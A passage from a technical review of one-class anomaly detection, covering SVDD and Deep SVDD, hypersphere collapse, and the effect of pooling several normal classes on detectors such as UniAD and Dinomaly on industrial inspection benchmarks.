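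The excess grows quickly with the number of features. For two balls of radius 1 in D dimensions, with centres 10 units apart, the enclosing ball has 6ᴰ/2 times their combined volume, or about 30 million times in ten dimensions. Even if the two balls touch, the factor in ten dimensions is 2¹⁰/2 = 512. These figures indicate how many outliers would be wrongly accepted only if outliers are spread evenly, as Tax assumed. Real OOD inputs may fall mostly within the gap or entirely outside it.

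If the discs stand for two domains, such as chest X-rays from two scanners, accepting images in the gap between them may be harmless or even useful, since a third scanner might produce healthy images that fall there. But the ball also becomes too tolerant in other directions. Suppose the horizontal feature reflects the scanner and the vertical one reflects disease. A ball fitted to the right-hand disc alone would reject any image displaced vertically by more than 1 unit from its centre. The pooled ball accepts a vertical displacement of up to √(36 - 25) ≈ 3.3 units there, and up to 6 units halfway between the scanners, so the difference between scanners makes the detector tolerate stronger signs of disease.

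### Why shrinking the ball does not help

Lowering C to remove the empty space lets the ball leave more points outside, but if the training points are symmetric about the origin, this can change only the radius. The centre stays at the origin for every value of C, because the centre is unique and any other centre would have an equally good mirror image.

| Radius | Normal data rejected | Accepted area, relative to normal data | Share of accepted area without normal data |
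|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 18 times | 94% |
| 5.5 | 21% | 15 times | 95% |
| 5 | 52% | 12.5 times | 96% |
| 4 | 100% | 8 times | 100% |

Shrinking the ball excludes normal data near its edge but still leaves the gap in the middle inside it. At a radius of 4, the detector rejects all normal inputs and still accepts the origin.

When one group is rarer, the ball can exclude it and still cover part of the gap between the groups. If the previous section's groups of 950 and 50 identical points are placed at (-5, 0) and (5, 0), with ν = 0.20, their total weights are again 0.75 and 0.25, which puts the centre at (-2.5, 0). The radius is 2.5, the distance from the centre to the common group, so the ball extends from the common group to the midpoint of the gap and rejects the whole rare group. The rejected points still shift the centre towards them.

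### What a kernel repairs

With a Gaussian kernel, SVDD fits one ball to the mapped data, but the inputs that map into that ball can form several separate regions. The OC-SVM calculation for the two groups of identical points applies unchanged, so SVDD rejects the midpoint once γ exceeds about 0.024. In *Support Vector Clustering*, Ben-Hur, Horn and colleagues (2001) note that polynomial kernels, by contrast, do not give a tight boundary around a cluster.

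Ben-Hur and colleagues used the splitting of the region to find clusters in unlabelled data. They fitted the ball, then checked 20 positions along the straight line between two training points. If any position fell outside the ball, they did not link the two points. Points connected through a chain of links formed a cluster. On a toy dataset of 183 points, a kernel with γ = 1 gave one smooth boundary with six support vectors. As they raised γ to 48, the boundary tightened and split several times.

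In a second toy dataset, random scatter blurred the gaps between a central cluster of 50 points and two surrounding rings of 150 and 300 points. When Ben-Hur and colleagues allowed no training outliers, the two rings stayed joined at every kernel width. With ν = 0.3 and γ = 1, the rings separated easily. Even a small overlap between groups can therefore prevent a split unless the user lets the detector reject some valid data, in this case up to 30% of it.

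When the measurements of 150 iris flowers are reduced to two features, two of the three species overlap. Separating them required ν = 0.6 and γ = 6, but these settings split the boundary around the third species in two. A detector does not need to separate overlapping species, because there is no empty gap between them to reject. But the result shows that the problem with a single kernel width, described in the previous section, occurs on real data.

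The kernel also failed on Isolet, a collection of spoken letters with 617 features. As Ben-Hur and colleagues raised γ, the result jumped from a single cluster with very few support vectors to a separate cluster for each training point, with every point a support vector. They found no useful setting in between. The data clustered well after they reduced the number of features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data varies most. A kernel therefore helps only when the features are suitable.

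A kernel also does not solve the problem of choosing settings without example outliers. Tax and Duin (2001) note that training data from one class supports only one side of the boundary, so it is hard to decide how closely the boundary should fit in each direction.

Using several balls is another way to avoid the gap. *Multi-Class Data Description for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Lee, Yu and Yu, 2020) fits one ball to each class, which requires class labels.

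### Using a few known outliers

SVDD can also use examples of outliers, which Tax and Duin introduced as a way to tighten the boundary. For each known outlier zⱼ, the training problem gains a constraint with the inequality reversed:

‖φ(zⱼ) - a‖² ≥ R² - ηⱼ

Here the slack ηⱼ ≥ 0 records how far the outlier lies inside the ball, again in squared distance, and a second constant sets the penalty for it. If δⱼ is the multiplier for this constraint, the same derivation as before gives

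a = Σ αᵢ φ(xᵢ) - Σ δⱼ φ(zⱼ), with Σ αᵢ - Σ δⱼ = 1

Outliers enter with a minus sign, so they push the centre away. An outlier already well outside the ball has δⱼ = 0 and no effect.

Without a kernel, this can make matters worse for mixed data. Suppose the user knows of one outlier at (0, 3), above the gap between the two discs, and sets both penalties high enough to rule out slack. The ball has to move down until the outlier is on its surface, and grow to keep both discs inside. Its centre is now (0, -5.25) and its radius 8.25. Its area has increased by 89%, mostly below the discs, and it still contains the origin. If the known outlier is at the origin, no ball can exclude it and keep both discs, because a ball that contains two points also contains the line segment between them.

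A Gaussian kernel makes known outliers more useful, though their effect can be very local. In the example with two equally common groups, γ = 0.01 makes the kernel too wide, and the detector accepts the midpoint. Adding the midpoint as a known outlier, with a high penalty, gives it a multiplier of about 0.75 and moves the boundary to pass through it. But the detector still accepts an input at (1, 0), which is one unit from the midpoint and 4 units from the nearest normal data. The boundary moves no further because the constraint requires only that the outlier not be inside the ball.

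The same outlier may be more useful for choosing the kernel width. A user who holds it back from training can see that γ = 0.01 accepts it and γ = 0.1 rejects it. The narrower kernel, γ = 0.1, also rejects the input at (1, 0), which was not among the user's examples. This works only if the known outliers reveal the relevant gaps in the normal data. Both widths would reject an outlier far from all the normal data, so it would not help the user choose between them.

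## Deep SVDD: learning the features as well

Deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD) trains a neural network to map normal inputs close to one point, then scores a new input by its distance from that point. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Deep One-Class Classification*. Classical SVDD fits a ball around the training data using features the user chose in advance, and with a kernel it needs the similarity between every pair of training inputs. Deep SVDD learns the features while it shrinks the ball, and its training time grows linearly with the amount of data.

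Learning the features also creates a new risk that the network will bring the normal data together by discarding information. If the data contains several classes, the network can bring the data closest together by discarding the information that distinguishes the classes.

### The two objectives

Let φ(x) be the network's output for an input x. In the original experiments this was a list of 32 numbers for handwritten digits and 128 for photographs. The centre c is a fixed point in the same space. Soft-boundary Deep SVDD chooses the radius R and the network's weights to minimise

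R² + (1/(νn)) Σ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) - c‖² - R²) + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wₗ‖²

The first two terms are the SVDD objective with C = 1/(νn), except that a neural network replaces the kernel's map and the centre is fixed. The third term, called weight decay, discourages large weights. ‖Wₗ‖² is the sum of the squared weights in layer l, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For a given network, raising R² by a small amount increases the first term of the objective by that amount. It reduces the second term by 1/(νn) times that amount for every training input outside the ball. Raising R² therefore lowers the objective as long as more than νn inputs lie outside, so at the best radius, at most a share ν of the training data lies outside the ball. The parameter ν thus has the same meaning as in the OC-SVM.

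One-class Deep SVDD drops the radius and minimises

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) - c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wₗ‖²

This version pulls every training input towards the centre, including those already close to it. Ruff and colleagues proposed it for training data that is almost entirely normal, and it did slightly better than the soft-boundary version in their main experiments. The results below are for this version unless stated otherwise.

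### Training and scoring

Ruff and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from that list. They used the compressing half as the starting point for Deep SVDD, passed the training images through it once, and fixed the centre c at the mean of the outputs. Gradient descent then adjusted the weights in small steps to reduce the objective, over 250 passes through the data. For the soft-boundary version, they recalculated R after every five passes.

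The anomaly score of a new input is its squared distance from the centre:

s(x) = ‖φ(x) - c‖²

The soft-boundary version subtracts R² from every score, so inputs outside the ball get positive scores. This does not change the ranking of the scores, and therefore does not change the AUROC. Unlike a kernel method, the trained detector does not need to store training data.

### Hypersphere collapse

A network that maps every input to c makes the distance term zero, but it gives every input the same score, so it cannot detect outliers. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse. Others call it mode collapse, and *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) calls it pattern collapse.

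Collapse does not show up in the training loss, because the loss depends only on normal inputs. An ideal detector, which maps normal inputs to c and everything else far away, has the same distance loss as a collapsed one, which maps everything to c.

Ruff and colleagues proved that certain design choices make collapse possible, and they derived three conditions for avoiding it.

- **The centre must be fixed, and it must differ from the output of a network whose weights are all zero.** A network without bias terms that uses ReLU activations (which replace negative numbers with 0) outputs 0 for every input when its weights are zero. If training could also move the centre to 0, the loss would vanish.
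- **The network must not have bias terms.** A bias is a constant that a layer adds whatever its input. A layer that computes Wx + b can set W to zero and output b every time, and the later layers can turn b into c.
- **The activation functions must not be bounded, except by 0.** The sigmoid function, for example, never exceeds 1. If some feature is at least 0.1 for every training input, a weight of 100 pushes the sigmoid above 0.9999 for all of them. The next layer can then use this nearly constant output as a bias. A ReLU unit stuck at its lower bound of 0 contributes nothing to the next layer, so it cannot serve this purpose.

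Even under these conditions, the network can map all the training data to c if one pixel has the same non-zero value in every training image. It can use that pixel as a bias and ignore the rest of the image. Its output would still change for a new image in which that pixel differs.

### Later remedies for collapse

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes how to prevent collapse as a recurring question in deep one-class classification. In *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) wanted to allow bias terms again, because removing them may worsen the features. They tested two additions to the loss.

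One addition also trains the network to predict random yes-or-no labels for each image from its features. The labels change at every training step, so the network can do no better than assign each answer a probability of one half, which a collapsed network can also do. The random task therefore disturbs training as the network moves towards collapse, but adds no penalty for collapsing.

The other addition penalises the network when the features vary too little within a batch of training images. If v is their average variance and d a threshold, the penalty is max(0, d - v). Chong and colleagues started with d = 0.1 and divided it by 10 every three passes through the data, so the protection soon became very weak. In preliminary tests, a fixed threshold prevented collapse but made it much harder for the network to learn useful features.

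Neither addition reliably prevented collapse. At the two higher learning rates tested by Chong and colleagues, the standard network and both modified ones collapsed. At the lowest rate, a network with bias terms and neither addition performed about as well as the standard one, with an average AUROC of 67.7% against 67.9% in the one-vs-rest test on CIFAR-10. The original conditions therefore did not prevent collapse at the higher rates and were not clearly necessary at the lowest.

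*DASVDD* (2021) instead discourages collapse by keeping the whole autoencoder and minimising the reconstruction error while shrinking the ball. A network that gives every image the same features cannot reconstruct different images from them, so collapse raises the reconstruction error. The centre and the bias terms can therefore change during training.

### Results with one normal class

Ruff and colleagues ran one-vs-rest tests of Deep SVDD on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. On MNIST, its AUROC averaged 94.8% over the ten classes, compared with 91.3% for the OC-SVM and 89.7% for an autoencoder that used its reconstruction error as the score. Learning the features brought no clear gain on CIFAR-10, where Deep SVDD and the OC-SVM both averaged 64.8% and a kernel density estimate reached 64.9%. The OC-SVM did have a small advantage, because the researchers chose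 its kernel width using some of the test images.

The kernel density estimate did better than the deep methods on deer, frogs and trucks. Ruff and colleagues noticed that images within these classes share a global layout or colour, as when a truck appears between street and sky. Their network may have suited these classes poorly because it detected local patterns.

Later methods scored far higher on CIFAR-10. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) compiled the following one-vs-rest results in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, a study of how much example outliers help image detectors.

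| Method | Information used besides the normal images | AUROC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | None | 64.8% |
| CSI | None | 94.3% |
| PANDA | A network trained on ImageNet | 96.2% |
| CLIP | 400 million images with text, and the name of the normal class | 98.5% |

CSI trains a network to treat altered copies of the same image as similar, and strongly distorted copies and other images as different. The network therefore has to retain details that Deep SVDD can discard. PANDA starts from pre-trained features and applies the Deep SVDD objective with a safeguard against collapse. Its result suggests that the objective can be useful if the network already has good features.

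CLIP, a model that matches images with text, needed no training on CIFAR-10. But pre-training does not help everywhere. On MNIST, CLIP reached only 59.0%, far below Deep SVDD. Liznerski and colleagues also caution that the pre-training data may include the kinds of object that later serve as outliers, which would inflate the results.

### Are the centre and radius arbitrary?

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* that Deep SVDD's boundary is inaccurate because the method sets both its centre and its radius by rules of thumb. The centre is the average output of a network that has not yet learned the task, and the radius is a quantile of the distances from the centre.

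The objection is stronger for the centre than for the radius. In the soft-boundary version, the quantile is the exact optimum for a given network, as shown above, although the network and the radius are not updated together. The one-class version has no radius to optimise, and the radius does not affect the AUROC in either version. The centre is arbitrary, but letting it move freely would make collapse possible. Ruff and colleagues also got similar results with other centres, perhaps because training moves the data towards whichever centre the user picks.

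Yang and colleagues' IMD-AD learns the centre and radius as weights of the network's last layer. It also uses labelled outliers, and its objective rewards a wide margin between them and the normal data. A collapsed network cannot provide such a margin. In the one-vs-rest test on CIFAR-10, IMD-AD reached 83.4%, compared with 64.8% for Deep SVDD.

Much of this gain may come from the outliers used in training. Yang and colleagues trained IMD-AD on 5,000 normal images and about 4,500 outliers, which were 10% of the images from the other nine classes. The detector had to reject these same classes in the test. The comparison therefore does not show how much a learned centre and radius would help a user who has only normal data.

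The same comparison includes DROCC, which creates artificial outliers close to the normal data during training. It reached 73.8% on CIFAR-10 without labelled outliers. On Fashion-MNIST, however, it scored 84.3%, below Deep SVDD's 90.3%.

### Why pooled classes conflict with the objective

If the normal data contains aeroplanes and cats, Deep SVDD has to map both to the same point. Any feature that differs between them keeps their outputs apart and raises the loss. The network can lower the loss by discarding such features, but those may be the ones needed to detect a new class.

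The first section's two discs of radius 1, centred at (-5, 0) and (5, 0), illustrate this. Suppose the network is a projection, φ(x) = w·x, where w is a vector of length 1. Its output is one number, the point's position along the direction of w. Because w cannot shrink to zero, the network cannot collapse completely.

The mean output is 0 for every direction, so c = 0 and the loss is the variance of the outputs. Within each disc, the variance along any direction is 0.25. Along the first axis, the distance of the discs from the overall mean adds 5² = 25. The variance is therefore 25.25 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. If w makes an angle a with the first axis, the loss is

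25.25 cos²a + 0.25 sin²a = 0.25 + 25 cos²a

This is smallest at a = 90°, where the network keeps the second coordinate and discards the first, the one that separates the two classes.

Suppose a new class fills a disc of radius 1 centred at (15, 0). Its second coordinates have the same distribution as those of the normal data, so the AUROC is 50%. If the network had kept the first coordinate, the new class would have scored at least 14² = 196 and the normal points at most 6² = 36, giving an AUROC of 100%.

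When the training data is only the right-hand disc and c is at the mean output, every direction gives the same objective value, 0.25, so none is preferred. A direction picked at random then separates the new class perfectly 87% of the time, failing only if it lies within about 11.5° of the second axis. Adding the second normal class makes the second axis minimize the objective, and this is the one direction along which the new class cannot be distinguished from the normal data at all.

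Discarding a feature can also help. If the discs represent two scanners and the second coordinate reflects disease, the projection ignores the scanner and keeps the sign of disease. It accepts a vertical displacement of at most 1 unit, whereas the classical ball around both discs accepted up to 6. Unlabelled training data does not show whether the discarded feature is irrelevant, like the scanner, or needed to detect a new class.

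A real network can compute more than projections. With ReLU units it can compute |x₁|, the absolute value of the first coordinate, which folds the two discs onto each other. With the centre at 5, this feature would detect both the class at (15, 0) and one in the gap at (0, 0). But its variance is 0.25, the same as the second coordinate's, so the objective doesn't favour it. If the discs were slightly wider horizontally than vertically, the objective would again favour the second coordinate.

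Protection against collapse does not solve this problem either. The second coordinate's variance of 0.25 already exceeds the initial threshold of 0.1 in the variance penalty of Chong and colleagues. The penalty applies when features vary too little, regardless of which differences they preserve. A later section covers the theoretical limits on what such training can retain.

### Tests with several normal classes

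Liznerski and colleagues ran Deep SVDD in leave-one-class-out tests on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-30, a set of 30 ImageNet classes. Its AUROC averaged 52.2% on CIFAR-10 and 49.7% on ImageNet-30, about the same as guessing. On CIFAR-10, the results for each held-out class ranged from 39.6% for cats to 62.3% for aeroplanes, but each is an average of only two training runs, and some differed widely between runs. On ImageNet-30, all 30 results fell between 42.0% and 54.7%.

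The same study's results for Deep SAD and CLIP help to interpret these figures. Deep SAD pulls normal images towards a centre, as Deep SVDD does, but also pushes example outliers away from it. Here the outliers were random images from classes that did not appear in the test. CLIP received the names of all the normal classes, so it had the class labels that pooled training leaves out.

| Method | CIFAR-10, one normal class | CIFAR-10, nine normal classes | ImageNet-30, one normal class | ImageNet-30, 29 normal classes |
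|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 64.8% | 52.2% | 61.1% | 49.7% |
| Deep SAD with random images | 94.5% | 84.2% | 96.7% | 88.8% |
| CLIP with class names | 98.5% | 92.2% | 99.9% | 97.8% |

All three methods did worse with several normal classes, so part of the drop is probably because the task is harder. However, Deep SAD's and CLIP's results show that the images contain enough information to recognise most held-out classes, even though simple detectors using raw pixels often failed on the same CIFAR-10 test, as the first section described.

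These results fit the projection example but do not prove that the same mechanism caused them. Deep SVDD was already weak with one normal class, so its features may have been poor for other reasons. The random images encouraged Deep SAD to keep more features, but they also provided information about data outside the normal classes.

Pooled training can work well when the outliers differ from all the normal classes in the same way. Chong and colleagues treated all ten classes of CIFAR-10 as normal and made outliers by drawing random coloured strokes on the photographs. The standard Deep SVDD reached 85.7% on this test, compared with 67.9% in their one-vs-rest test, which has one normal class. An OC-SVM using features from a pre-trained network fell from 75.3% in the one-vs-rest test to 66.7% in the pooled test.

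We would expect this from the projection example. A stroke looks out of place on an aeroplane or a cat, so the network can ignore the difference between aeroplanes and cats and still detect the stroke. But the setting was more favourable than normal one-class training, because Chong and colleagues started from a pre-trained network and used data containing outliers to decide which stage of training to keep.

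### Empty areas inside the learned ball

A network that keeps the differences between classes has the same problem as the classical ball. The reconstruction term in *DASVDD* can lead to this. In the projection example, the best reconstruction has an average squared error of 0.25 from the first coordinate and 25.25 from the second. Keeping the first axis therefore gives the lower reconstruction error, while keeping the second gives the smaller ball. The network keeps the first axis if the reconstruction error has more weight than the distance loss.

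The class at (15, 0) is then easy to detect, but the centre lies in the gap between the two normal classes, so a new class around (0, 0) would again look more normal than any normal input.

Xiao, Sun and Fan (2023), in *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection*, found a similar gap in a trained network. They used Deep SVDD to map normal data from a thyroid dataset to two dimensions and plotted the result. The ball contained a large empty area, but shrinking the ball would have left many normal points outside.

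The objective allows this because it depends only on distance from the centre. Outputs spread evenly over a disc of radius √2 and outputs on a thin ring of radius 1 both have an average squared distance of 1, even though the middle of the ring is empty. An OOD input mapped to the centre of the ring therefore gets the most normal score possible.

Xiao and colleagues train the network so that its outputs follow a chosen distribution, such as an even spread over the surface of a sphere. The anomaly score is the distance from that surface, so points inside the sphere also count as abnormal. The surface worked better than a filled ball in most of their experiments. They also require the network to preserve enough information to reconstruct the input, because otherwise it could map any data, normal or not, to the chosen distribution.

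The thyroid plot shows that a learned ball can describe the normal data poorly, but it doesn't show how many OOD inputs would land in the empty area. An even spread may also have a drawback for pooled classes, because it closes the gaps between their outputs, so an input that lies between two classes may end up among the normal data.

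## One inspection model for many kinds of product

Factory inspection allows a direct test of pooled training, because researchers can train a method separately on each type of product, train it again on all the types together, and compare how well the two versions find defects in the same test images. Zhiyuan You and colleagues did this in *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection*. Under pooled training, six earlier methods lost between 6 and 19 percentage points of AUROC, while the paper's own method, UniAD, lost almost nothing.

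### The MVTec AD dataset

*MVTec AD* (Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues, 2019) contains 5,354 photographs of 15 categories of product. Ten categories are objects, such as bottles, screws and toothbrushes, and five are surfaces (carpet, grid, leather, tile and wood). The 3,629 training images show no defects. The test set contains 467 defect-free images and 1,258 images with defects. The researchers made these defects by hand, in 73 types that include scratches, dents and missing parts. The number of training images per category ranges from 60 for toothbrushes to 391 for hazelnuts.

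For separate and pooled training alike, You and colleagues calculated the AUROC within each category and averaged the 15 results.

### Patch SVDD and other earlier methods

Deep SVDD does poorly on MVTec AD even with a separate model for each product, averaging 59.2%. *Patch SVDD* (Yi and Yoon, 2020) adapted it by cutting each image into small square patches and computing features for each patch. Pulling all the patches towards one centre did not work well because, even for a single product, some patches show the background and others show different parts of the object.

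Patch SVDD therefore has no centre. Training pulls together only the features of patches that lie near each other in an image. The network also learns to predict the relative position of two neighbouring patches, so the features have to describe what each patch shows. A patch's anomaly score is its distance to the nearest normal patch stored from training, and an image's score is the highest score among its patches. With one centre, the AUROC was 70.3%. Replacing the centre with pairs of nearby patches raised it to 73.9%, and adding the position task raised it to 92.1%.

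Patch SVDD thus copes with varied content within one product, but much of the gain disappears when the products are pooled. You and colleagues reported these averages:

| Method | How it detects defects | Separate | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch SVDD | Distance to the nearest normal patch | 92.1% | 76.8% |
| Uninformed Students | Networks that imitate another network only on normal images | 87.7% | 74.5% |
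| MKD | A similar method that compares several layers | 87.8% | 81.9% |
| PaDiM | Distance from the distribution of pre-trained features | 95.5% | 84.2% |
| CutPaste | Training on artificial defects made by pasting image pieces | 96.1% | 77.5% |
| DRAEM | Reconstruction, with artificial defects in training | 98.0% | 88.1% |
| UniAD | Reconstruction of pre-trained features | 96.6% | 96.5% |

Patch SVDD's average fell from 94.5% to 70.1% on the five surfaces and from 90.8% to 80.1% on the ten objects. An empty region inside a ball cannot explain this drop, because the method doesn't use a ball to score images. One possible reason is that a defect in one product resembles a normal patch of another. A dark stain on a carpet, for example, may look like leather. The network may also learn less precise features when it has to cover 15 products.

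The table may exaggerate the harm from pooling. The earlier methods' separate scores come mostly from the papers that introduced them, but You et al. produced the pooled scores by running public code. Settings chosen for one product at a time may work poorly on the pooled data.

But other methods show the same pattern. *Dinomaly* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports results for SimpleNet, which is trained with artificial anomalies made by adding noise to pre-trained features. Pooling the products into one model reduced SimpleNet's AUROC from 99.6% to 95.3% on MVTec AD. On Real-IAD, a dataset of 30 products photographed from five angles, the AUROC fell from 88.5% to 57.2%, not far above chance.

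### Why a reconstruction network copies defects

Reconstruction methods use the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. They assume that a network trained only on normal products will reproduce defects badly, but a network that returns its input unchanged reproduces defects perfectly too. You et al. call this the "identical shortcut". A layer that computes xW + b can learn it by setting W to the identity matrix and b to zero.

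A toy example shows why pooling encourages copying. Suppose each image has two features, which are (t, 0) for normal screws and (0, t) for normal tiles, where t varies from image to image. A linear network trained only on screws can learn to map (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 0). It then reconstructs a defective screw at (3, 2) as (3, 0), with a squared error of 4.

If the same network also has to reproduce tiles, it must return both (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged. The identity is the only linear map that does this, so the network now returns the defective screw as (3, 2), with an error of 0. A nonlinear network could still turn it into (3, 0) while reproducing every normal screw and tile, but copying every input also gives a training loss of zero, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor the solution that detects the defect.

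You et al. observed behaviour that fits this explanation. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer on the pooled data. In all three, the AUROC rose and then fell while the training loss continued to shrink. When they trained the fully connected network separately on each category, its AUROC kept rising as the loss fell. The fully connected network trained on pooled data had a smaller reconstruction error but was much worse at detecting defects.

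A user could not stop training at the best point, because finding that point requires defective images. Copying is the opposite of hypersphere collapse, because the network keeps all the information in its input instead of none.

### How UniAD discourages copying

UniAD first uses a network trained on ImageNet to convert the image into a 14 × 14 grid with a list of features at each position. It then reconstructs these features rather than the image itself. The error at each position shows where a defect may be, and the largest error after smoothing is the image's score.

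The reconstruction network is a transformer, whose main component is the attention layer. This layer computes a new list of features for each position as a weighted average of the features at all positions:

y = softmax(qxᵀ / √C) x

Here x contains the features of the 196 positions, C is the number of features per position, and q contains one query for each position. A query is a list of numbers that the layer compares with the features at every position. The softmax function turns the resulting similarity scores into weights that add up to 1. To copy its input, the layer must give each position's own features a weight near 1, so each query must closely match the features at its own position.

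UniAD's first countermeasure is the layer-wise query decoder. The decoder, the half of the transformer that produces the reconstruction, uses queries that are learned during training and are the same for every image. These queries should match normal features better than defective ones, so a layer that uses them should have trouble copying a defect. A standard decoder introduces the queries only in its first layer, but UniAD's decoder introduces them in all four of its layers. You et al. describe their argument as a rough analysis, since it considers only a single layer.

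The second countermeasure, neighbour-masked attention, prevents a position from using its own features or those in the surrounding 7 × 7 block, so the network has to infer what belongs there from the rest of the image. Masking only the position itself is less effective because adjacent positions have similar features.

The third countermeasure, feature jittering, adds random noise to the features during training, and the network learns to recover the original ones. At the default setting, the noise is typically somewhat larger than the features. Copying the noisy input now produces an error, so the network does better by mapping the input back to a normal product.

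### How much each countermeasure helps

You and colleagues trained versions of UniAD with different combinations of the three countermeasures. The pooled AUROC on MVTec AD was:

| Learned queries | No masking or jittering | Masking only | Jittering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| First decoder layer | 87.6% | 96.1% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
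| Every decoder layer | 95.0% | 95.8% | 94.9% | 96.5% |

Adding queries in the first layer brings the largest gain, 18.1 points. From there, any one of the three countermeasures raises the AUROC to at least 95.0%, and the other two together add at most 1.5 points more. The countermeasures therefore seem to be alternative solutions to the same problem.

The results for separate training support this interpretation. With queries only in the first layer and no other countermeasure, the AUROC was 94.7% for separate models and 87.6% for the pooled model. The three countermeasures together raised the pooled score by 8.9 points but the separate score by only 1.9. For this network, copying probably causes most of the harm from pooling.

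UniAD also depends on leaving the pre-trained features unchanged. When You and colleagues trained the feature extractor along with the rest of the network, the AUROC fell from 96.5% to 65.9%. They suspect that the extractor began to produce features that were easy to reconstruct but did not help distinguish defects, a risk that Deep SVDD shares.

You et al. compared mask sizes and noise levels by their AUROC on MVTec AD, so they did not choose these settings from normal data alone. Mask size made little difference, with AUROC between 96.3% and 96.5% for blocks of 5 × 5 to 9 × 9.

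UniAD lost little from pooling, but it was not the best detector for every product. Separate DRAEM models had a higher average, 98.0%, and the pooled UniAD model reached only 86.9% on capsules and 87.5% on screws.

### How much of the gap remains

Dinomaly, the reconstruction method of Guo and colleagues, uses features from DINOv2, a large vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images. It also discourages copying, in three ways:

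- During training, it randomly switches off units in the layers between the feature extractor and the decoder, which has an effect similar to jittering.
- Its decoder uses linear attention, a simpler form of attention that cannot concentrate on a single position.
- It reconstructs sums of features from several layers instead of each layer separately, and training puts less weight on positions that the network already reconstructs well.

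Dinomaly had a pooled AUROC of 98.4% on MVTec AD without these measures, compared with UniAD's 96.5%. The measures raised it to 99.6%. Much of the improvement over UniAD therefore probably comes from better features and other design changes. Guo and colleagues also found that feature extractors that were better at classifying ImageNet photographs tended to make better defect detectors.

*One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (Guo, Lu et al., 2025) added a step called context-aware recentering. It handles content that is normal in one setting but abnormal in another, a problem that preventing copying does not solve. A car, for instance, is normal on a motorway but not on a footpath. Dinomaly2 subtracts a summary of the whole image from the features at each position, so the same local content is represented differently in different settings. On VisA, a dataset of 12 products, the step raised the pooled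 AUROC from 98.2% to 98.9% in a shortened training run.

The following comparisons use the base-size versions of both methods:

| Method | Dataset | Separate | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly | MVTec AD | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Dinomaly | VisA | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Dinomaly | Real-IAD | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Dinomaly2 | MVTec AD | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Dinomaly2 | VisA | 99.2% | 99.2% |

The gap has essentially closed on MVTec AD and VisA, although scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference. On Real-IAD, pooling lowered Dinomaly's score by 2.7 points. The share of pairs in which a normal image scored higher than a defective one rose from 8.0% to 10.7%, an increase of about a third.

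A larger version of Dinomaly2 reached 92.1% on Real-IAD with pooled training, about the same as the separate Dinomaly models. Separate models might also benefit from the larger network and the new step, so this result does not show that the gap has closed on Real-IAD too.

Real-IAD contains more products than the other two datasets, but this may not be the only reason for its larger gap. *SwinAD* (2026) describes Real-IAD's images as more varied within each product, with cluttered backgrounds and small defects that closely resemble the normal parts around them. To test whether the number of products itself matters, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the kinds of image and defect the same.

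Two papers from 2026 extend pooled training to more varied data. *MambaADv2* includes a test on 60 categories of everyday photographs and another that combines brain, liver and eye scans. *Dual Prototype-Conditioned Diffusion Model for Scalable Multi-Class Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* targets large numbers of categories. On cables in MVTec AD, its model located defective pixels with an AUROC of 98.9%, compared with 97.3% for UniAD. The paper does not compare the model with Dinomaly on this task, so the result does not establish an advance over the strongest results of 2025.

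### One threshold for all products

Averaging the AUROC over categories doesn't show whether a pooled model can use one threshold for every product. Suppose normal screws score between 5 and 6 and defective screws between 7 and 8, while normal tiles score between 1 and 2 and defective tiles between 3 and 4. The AUROC is 100% for each product, but any threshold that accepts the normal screws also accepts the defective tiles. If the test set contains equal numbers of all four kinds of image, the AUROC for the mixture is only 75%. The user would need a separate threshold for each product, and would therefore have to know which product each image shows.

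*Absolute-Unified Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Class-Agnostic Distribution Alignment* (2024) points out that earlier pooled methods were tested one category at a time, and reports that performance drops noticeably when the categories are mixed and one threshold has to be applied to every product. Guo and colleagues also found a drop for most of the methods they tested. On MVTec AD, UniAD's AUROC fell from 96.5% to 91.1%, and even the stronger Dinomaly2 fell from 99.8% to 98.9%. On VisA, Dinomaly2 fell from 99.2% to 97.8%, while UniAD stayed at about 89%.

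### Defects are not unseen categories

In all these inspection tests, the model has seen normal examples of every product in the test set, so its task is to find small defects in familiar products. Bergmann and colleagues created MVTec AD partly because the usual tests, which treat whole classes as outliers, did not show whether a method could find such small differences. But a high score on MVTec AD does not show that a detector would flag a product that was absent from its training data.

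Pooling can stop a model from detecting the wrong product. If a tile appears on the screw production line, a model trained only on screws should reject it, but a pooled model should accept it if it has no defects, because defect-free tiles are part of its normal data.

Zhiyuan You and colleagues tested UniAD on unseen categories, using CIFAR-10 with five normal classes and five OOD classes. For this test, they added features from a deeper layer of the pre-trained network because deeper layers contain more information about what kind of object an image shows. The choice of features thus depended on knowing what kind of OOD input to expect.

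UniAD averaged 87.2% over four ways of dividing the classes. PANDA, which had reached 96.2% with one normal class in the comparison described earlier, averaged 72.4%. FCDD, a hypersphere method, averaged 55.8%, or 78.9% when also trained on 10,000 images from another dataset as example outliers.

UniAD's score depended on which classes were normal. It scored 93.0% and 90.6% on the two divisions where cats, dogs, cars and trucks were all normal or all OOD, and 84.4% and 80.9% on the two that separated cats from dogs and cars from trucks. This pattern suggests that an unseen category is harder to detect when the normal data includes a similar one, though with only four divisions, other differences between the classes may have contributed.

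## Adding normal classes one at a time

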